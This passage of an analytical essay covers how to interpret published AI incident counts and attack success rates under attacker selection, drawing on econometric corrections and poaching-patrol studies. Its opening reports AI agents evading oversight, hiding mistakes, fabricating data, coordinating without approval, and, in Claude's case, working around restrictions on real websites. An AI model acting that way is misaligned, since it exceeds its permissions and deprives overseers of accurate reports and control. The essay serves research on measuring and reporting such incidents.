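OpenAI released its first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). All six cases occurred during training or evaluation and included attempts to hide mistakes and invent data.

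By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them critical but took months to discover or disclose them. Given such delays, OpenAI may not have found or published later cases yet, so the concentration in May and June doesn't show that agents behaved better afterwards.

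Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension should reduce future incidents of this kind even if Claude's behavior stays the same.

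The two companies' totals can't show whose agents are safer. OpenAI's cases include fabricated data in training, while Anthropic's report is about actions on outside websites. Even with identical definitions, the company with the better record could publish more cases, just as better-protected firms often report more incidents. In this invented example, Company X also runs five times as many sessions:

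| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Sessions with serious misbehavior | 30 | 20 |
| Share detected and published | 60% | 25% |
| Published cases | 18 | 5 |
| True rate per 100,000 sessions | 3 | 10 |

Company X has more than three times as many published cases, but its true rate is less than a third as high. To work out the true rates, an outsider would need each company's number of sessions and an estimate of how many cases it misses.

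### What reporting laws require

Reporting laws take some of these decisions away from companies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. These include deaths, violations of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, property or the environment.

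California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. The category includes catastrophic harm, loss of control over a model that causes injury or death, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline.

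These thresholds are high enough that a network of fake dating profiles would probably not meet California's, and many of the misuse cases that companies now publish voluntarily would not qualify either. California's reporting deadline also starts only when an incident is discovered, so a company that monitors its models poorly may have less to report than one that monitors them well.

The laws wouldn't supply the missing denominators either. A California report must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, but not the number of users, attempts or blocked requests. The OECD's common reporting framework could make national records more alike, but countries can adapt it to their own laws. Regulators could ask companies for the volume of use and the share they monitor, enough to calculate rates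 of detected incidents. The number of people who considered an attack and decided against it would still be unknown, because a company's logs begin only when someone uses the system.

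## Statistical corrections for attacker choice, and what they need

An analyst can sometimes correct a success rate for attackers' choices after the attacks have happened. Economists developed several of the methods for other purposes, such as estimating what people without jobs would earn if they worked. The methods estimate different quantities, so it helps to decide first which quantity is needed.

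### Strength, harm and displacement

In the deterrence example, 900 low-skill and 100 high-skill people all attack the weak defense, but only the high-skill people attack the strong one. Someone comparing the two defenses might ask any of these questions:

| Question | Figure that answers it | Weak defense | Strong defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong is it? | Standardized success rate for the 900:100 mix | 13% | 3.9% |
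| How much harm will occur? | Expected breaches × loss per breach (here 100) | 13,000 | 3,000 |
| Where will attackers go next? | Number who leave, and what each alternative offers them | Nobody leaves | 900 leave |

The strong defense's 30% attack success rate (ASR) would be useful to someone who has just detected an attack and wants to know how likely it is to succeed, but it is not the answer to any of these questions.

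An analyst measuring the strength of a defense has to remove the effect of which attackers chose to attack it, but an analyst forecasting harm should leave that effect in, because attacks that never happen do no damage.

Estimating displacement requires information about other targets. Suppose a neighboring system offers the same prize at the same cost, and low-skill attackers succeed there 8% of the time. Each would expect to gain 8 at a cost of 5, so all 900 would go there and cause 72 breaches. If the high-skill attackers stayed put, the stronger defense would have reduced total breaches from 130 to 102, but its owner would see a drop from 130 to 30.

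### Reweighting to a common attacker mix

Reweighting calculates the standardized success rate from recorded attacks. The records must include attempts by every type of attacker in the mix, and must identify each attacker's type or contain a proxy for it, such as the attacker's results on other targets.

In the example, no low-skill person tried the strong defense, so there is no success rate for the group that carries nine-tenths of the weight in the average. An analyst who drops that group and rescales the remaining weights will get 30%, the same as the original ASR.

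A few low-skill attempts wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the people who made them may be unusual. Suppose 50 of the 900 have an unrecorded talent that gives them a 10% chance of beating the strong defense. The other 850 have a chance of about 0.5%, so the average is still 1%. Only the 50 find an attack worthwhile, and about five succeed. Reweighting applies their 10% to all 900 low-skill people and gives a standardized rate of 12%, three times the true 3.9%. The estimate is also fragile, since each of the 50 represents 18 people and one more success would raise it by 1.8 percentage points.

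Reweighting therefore assumes that, within each type, the people who attacked were as likely to succeed as the people who didn't would have been. Manski (1988) writes in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* that researchers almost universally made this kind of assumption until the early 1970s, when economists began to question it.

### Heckman's selection model

*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) proposed a correction for hidden differences of this kind and applied it to women's labor supply. A survey records wages only for women who have jobs, and women with poor job offers may decide not to work. The average recorded wage will then be higher than the average that all women could earn.

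The method models the decision and the outcome together. For attackers, it would estimate the average result if everyone in the population attacked. In its simplest form,

$$E[y \mid \text{attack}] = \mu + c\,\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)}$$

Here $y$ is a numerical result, such as a score for how far an attacker got, and $\mu$ is its average over the whole population. $\Phi(a)$ is the share of people who attack, and $\phi(a)$ is the height of the normal (bell-shaped) curve at the corresponding point. The correction term $\lambda$ is close to zero when nearly everyone attacks and grows as fewer people do. The coefficient $c$ measures how strongly the hidden traits that lead people to attack also affect their results.

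Suppose a tester offers a randomly chosen half of the population a payment for trying. Without the payment, 50% try and their average score is 58. With it, 90% try and the average is 52. The values of $\lambda$ are about 0.80 and 0.20, so

$$c \approx \frac{58-52}{0.80-0.20} = 10, \qquad \mu \approx 52 - 10 \times 0.20 = 50$$

The model predicts that the average would have been 50 if everyone had tried. For that to be true, the 10% who refused even with the payment would have to average about 32. Nobody observed their scores, and the 32 comes from assuming that the hidden traits are normally distributed.

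This calculation works only if the payment, like the voucher in the company-security example, changes who attacks without changing how well each attacker does. If people who take the payment make only a token effort, their low scores will look like a lack of skill.

Researchers can run Heckman's model without a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, but the correction then depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. The correction also tends to be hard to separate from the other variables in the model, which can make the estimates very imprecise. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used some form of the method. Only four had a potentially valid variable of this kind, and the vast majority of the 25 contained errors in applying the method.

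One of those errors was using the standard version for yes-or-no outcomes. Analysts of attack data may be tempted to do the same, because an attack either succeeds or fails. Related models can handle such outcomes, but using them still requires a credible account of why people attack.

The method also requires data on people who didn't attack. An incident database has none, but a competition's organizers at least know which registered teams skipped a target. In the SaTML competition, the falling value of broken defenses can't be used the way the payment is used in the example. It surely affected who attacked those defenses, but it fell fastest for the ones that were easiest to break.

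Selection bias can vary between estimates from the same dataset. In a study of criminal sentencing in Pennsylvania, Bushway and colleagues found relatively little bias in the main estimates for race but potentially important bias in those for gender and ethnicity.

### Bounds

Instead of guessing how the missing attackers would have done, an analyst can calculate the answer for the best and worst cases. Manski showed that this gives a useful range whenever the outcome has known limits. For a success rate, the limits are 0 and 100%:

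$$P(\text{success}) = \underbrace{P(\text{success} \mid \text{observed})\,P(\text{observed})}_{\text{known}} + \underbrace{P(\text{success} \mid \text{unobserved})}_{\text{between 0 and 1}}\,P(\text{unobserved})$$

The width of the range equals the unobserved share of the population. More data of the same kind will make the estimates of the range's ends more precise but won't narrow it.

Manski's example came from a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and found 64 of them six months later. Of those 64, 21 had a home, or 33%. If none of the other 42 had a home, the rate for all 106 was 20%, and if all of them did, it was 59%. For women, the range was 10% to 65%. The ranges overlap, so the survey can't show whether men or women were more likely to have found a home.

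The same method applies to the strong defense. High-skill attackers are a tenth of the population and succeed 30% of the time, which contributes 3 percentage points to the standardized rate. The low-skill people contribute 0.9 times a success rate that nobody has observed. Each further assumption lowers the highest value that this rate could have:

| Assumption | Highest possible low-skill success rate | Range for the standardized rate |
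|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3% to 93% |
| Low-skill attackers do no better than high-skill ones | 30% | 3% to 30% |
| Low-skill people stayed away because a prize of 100 didn't cover a cost of 5 | 5% | 3% to 7.5% |

The true value, 3.9%, is in all three ranges, but only the last is entirely below the weak defense's 13%. The data can't show that the strong defense is stronger without an assumption about why low-skill people stayed away. These ranges treat the high-skill success rate of 30% as exact. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 40%, which would raise the top of the last range to 8.5%.

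An analyst who doesn't know the cost of an attempt can still put an upper limit on it from the same people's decision to attack the weak defense. They thought a 10% chance of success there was worth taking, so an attempt must have cost them less than 10. If the cost and the prize are the same at the strong defense, their chance there must also be below 10%, and the standardized rate can't exceed 12%. This limit is only slightly below 13%, but it requires no estimate of the cost.

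Bounds also help in the case of the 50 talented people. The reweighted estimate of 12% depends on the assumption that the other 850 would do equally well. If the analyst assumes only that they would do no better, the range is 3.5% to 12%.

### When attackers stay away for other reasons

The range of 3% to 7.5% depends on low-skill people knowing their chances of success. Suppose they believe they would succeed 1% of the time against the strong defense, but the true figure is 20%. They still stay away, so the records don't change. But the true standardized rate is 0.9 × 20% + 3% = 21%, which is far above the calculated range and worse than the weak defense's 13%.

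The strong defense has the lower standardized rate as long as low-skill people would succeed against it less than about 11.1% of the time. If they stay away whenever they think their chance is below 5%, they could be underestimating that chance by a factor of up to 2.2 and the strong defense would still have the lower rate.

Low-skill people may also avoid the strong defense for reasons unrelated to its strength. For example, its owner may be known for taking attackers to court. A general fear of prosecution can't explain their absence, because the same people attacked the weak defense. If the owner's reputation adds 15 to the expected cost of an attempt, low-skill people would stay away even if their chance of success were just under 20%, and the top of the range would be 21%. If they had never heard of the strong defense, we could infer nothing about their chances from their absence, and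 the top of the range would go back to 30%.

A small experiment could replace these assumptions. If a tester persuaded 26 randomly chosen low-skill people to make a real effort against the strong defense and all of them failed, the tester could be 95% confident that the success rate for such people is below 11.1%. If their true success rate were 1%, all 26 would fail with 77% probability. In this example, any payment above 4 would persuade them, because they already expect to gain 1 from an attempt that costs 5.

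Where no such experiment is possible, publishing the range at each step is better than publishing only the narrowest one. A reader who doubts that attackers knew their odds can then still use the 3% to 30% range. Manski argues in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty* that economists have often used assumptions too strong to be believable to get a single precise answer.

### Estimating attackers' preferences from their choices

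If attackers choose among several targets, their choices may reveal what they want and what deters them. Analysts can use these choices to try to predict where attacks will go, including after a defense changes. They usually use a quantal response model, in which people choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one.

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) developed the idea for games in which every player makes such mistakes and expects the others to make them too. As the mistakes become rarer, the predictions approach a Nash equilibrium.

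Security researchers often use a version called subjective utility quantal response (SUQR). It gives each target $i$ a score and converts the scores into probabilities of attack:

$$U_i = w_1 c_i + w_2 R_i + w_3 P_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{U_i}}{\sum_j e^{U_j}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the probability that the target is guarded, $R_i$ is the attacker's reward for succeeding, and $P_i$ is the penalty for being caught. The analyst finds the weights $w$ that best fit past attacks, then changes $c_i$ to predict where attackers would go. This requires data on every target attackers considered, including the ones they left alone, but an AI company usually sees only the attacks on its own models.

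To infer how strong a defense is from attackers' choices, an analyst needs separate evidence of how reliably attackers pick the better option. In the earlier example, about 82% of attackers chose system A, where they expected to gain 20, over system B, where they expected to gain 5. In the model, a reliability of $\lambda = 0.1$ produces this share, since 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. But a reliability of 0.3 and a difference in gains of only 5 also give 1.5, and so the same 82%. The prize at A is worth 100, so if the expected gain at B is 5 in both cases, attackers succeed at A 20% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second.

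A good fit to past behavior is also weak evidence for the model. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further assumptions, quantal response equilibrium can explain any pattern of behavior in any game of the standard type. The analyst therefore has to test the model's predictions against behavior that wasn't used to fit it.

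### Predicting where poachers will strike

Wildlife parks provide such a test. For years, rangers in Uganda have recorded where they patrolled and where they found snares or other signs of poaching. These records have their own selection problem, because rangers find poaching only where they look, and they miss many snares even there.

Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, studied 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park. They objected that SUQR assumes rangers see every sign of poaching, that the number of poachers is known, and that past attacks don't affect later ones. Their model, also called CAPTURE, separately estimated how likely poachers were to attack each square kilometer and how likely rangers were to notice. They tested both models on later years by comparing the scores for places where rangers found poaching with the scores for places where they didn't.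 For commercially hunted animals, CAPTURE gave the higher score to the place with detected poaching 75% of the time and SUQR did so 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A year later, CAPTURE did much worse on a different test. *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, by Kar, Ford and colleagues, aimed to forecast where poachers would attack, not just where rangers would find evidence. It used a score on which predicting attacks everywhere earns 1. For 2015, CAPTURE scored 1.08. A version that used the previous period's patrols, the only ones a forecaster would know, scored 0.87. The paper's own system, INTERCEPT, scored 3.46. It combines five decision trees, which are sets of yes-or-no rules about a place, and doesn't estimate how poachers weigh rewards against risks.

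The margin is probably somewhat inflated, because Kar and colleagues compared 193 variants of 41 models on the same two years of data. But they identified a plausible reason for CAPTURE's failure. If rangers find poaching in 2% of places, poachers may have attacked 4% of places and rangers noticed half the attacks, or poachers may have attacked 20% and rangers noticed a tenth. CAPTURE could fit the detections well and still badly misestimate the attacks, and it sometimes predicted that attacks were nearly certain across most of the park. Counts of detected AI misuse have the same ambiguity.

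Field tests provide better evidence than old records, because researchers can send rangers to places they rarely visit. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, did this in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They didn't tell the rangers which areas the model considered risky. The table shows the share of patrolled square kilometers where rangers found poaching:

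| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 33% | 24% | 20% |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 47% | 21% | 8% |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 33% | 13% | 0% |
| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 32% | 8% | 0% |

The predictions ranked the areas correctly every time, but the first trial is weaker evidence than it looks because rangers walked about 4.0 km in each high-risk square and 1.3 km in each low-risk one. Per kilometer walked, they found poaching about half as often in the high-risk squares as in the low-risk ones. The first Srepok trial is more convincing because rangers walked between 2.3 and 2.8 km per square in all three groups and found poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk squares and none of 36 low-risk ones.

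The models in these trials learned where poaching tends to occur, not what poachers want. They can therefore help rangers decide where to look next month, but it is less clear that they could predict how poachers would respond to a very different patrol plan. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, the weight on patrols, which should measure how much patrols deter poachers, changed from −1.78 in 2013 to −17.39 in 2014 for one type of poaching in one season. Nguyen and colleagues interpret such changes as a shift in how poachers and rangers interact, but the changes could also mean that the data don't determine the weight precisely. In either case, a forecast based on the 2013 weight would have been far off in 2014.

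*Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence of how poachers respond, using records from two Ugandan parks from 2010 to 2016. The analysis gives each square kilometer its own baseline and adjusts for current patrols, because rangers who patrol less also find less. In the year-by-year analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in patrolling was associated with about 26% lower odds of finding poaching in the same place the next year. In Queen Elizabeth National Park, the odds were only about 7% lower when the analysis compared one three-month period with the next.

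They also found that poaching was more likely in places where nearby poaching had recently increased, which they interpret as poachers moving away from patrols. That is plausible, but a new group of poachers working across the whole area would produce the same pattern, because the baselines account for places that are always attractive but not for a temporary surge. The evidence that patrols deter poachers is therefore stronger than the evidence about where the poachers go.

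### What a published success rate should report

Readers can use these corrections only if the organizers of a test publish enough about the attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting how accurate the judge is for each system and attack method. To allow for attackers' choices, a published rate should come with:

- who attacked, how the organizers recruited them, and some measure of their skill from other targets;
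- how attackers came to face each target, whether by random assignment, in a fixed order or by choice, and whether they could switch;
- the number of attempts and of distinct attackers at each target, broken down by skill where possible;
- the stopping rule, including any limit on tries or time and whether attackers had to stop after a success;
- the incentives, including prizes, penalties for failure, and any change in a target's value during the test;
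- who gave up, including how many people could have attacked a target but never tried, and how many tries the others made before quitting.
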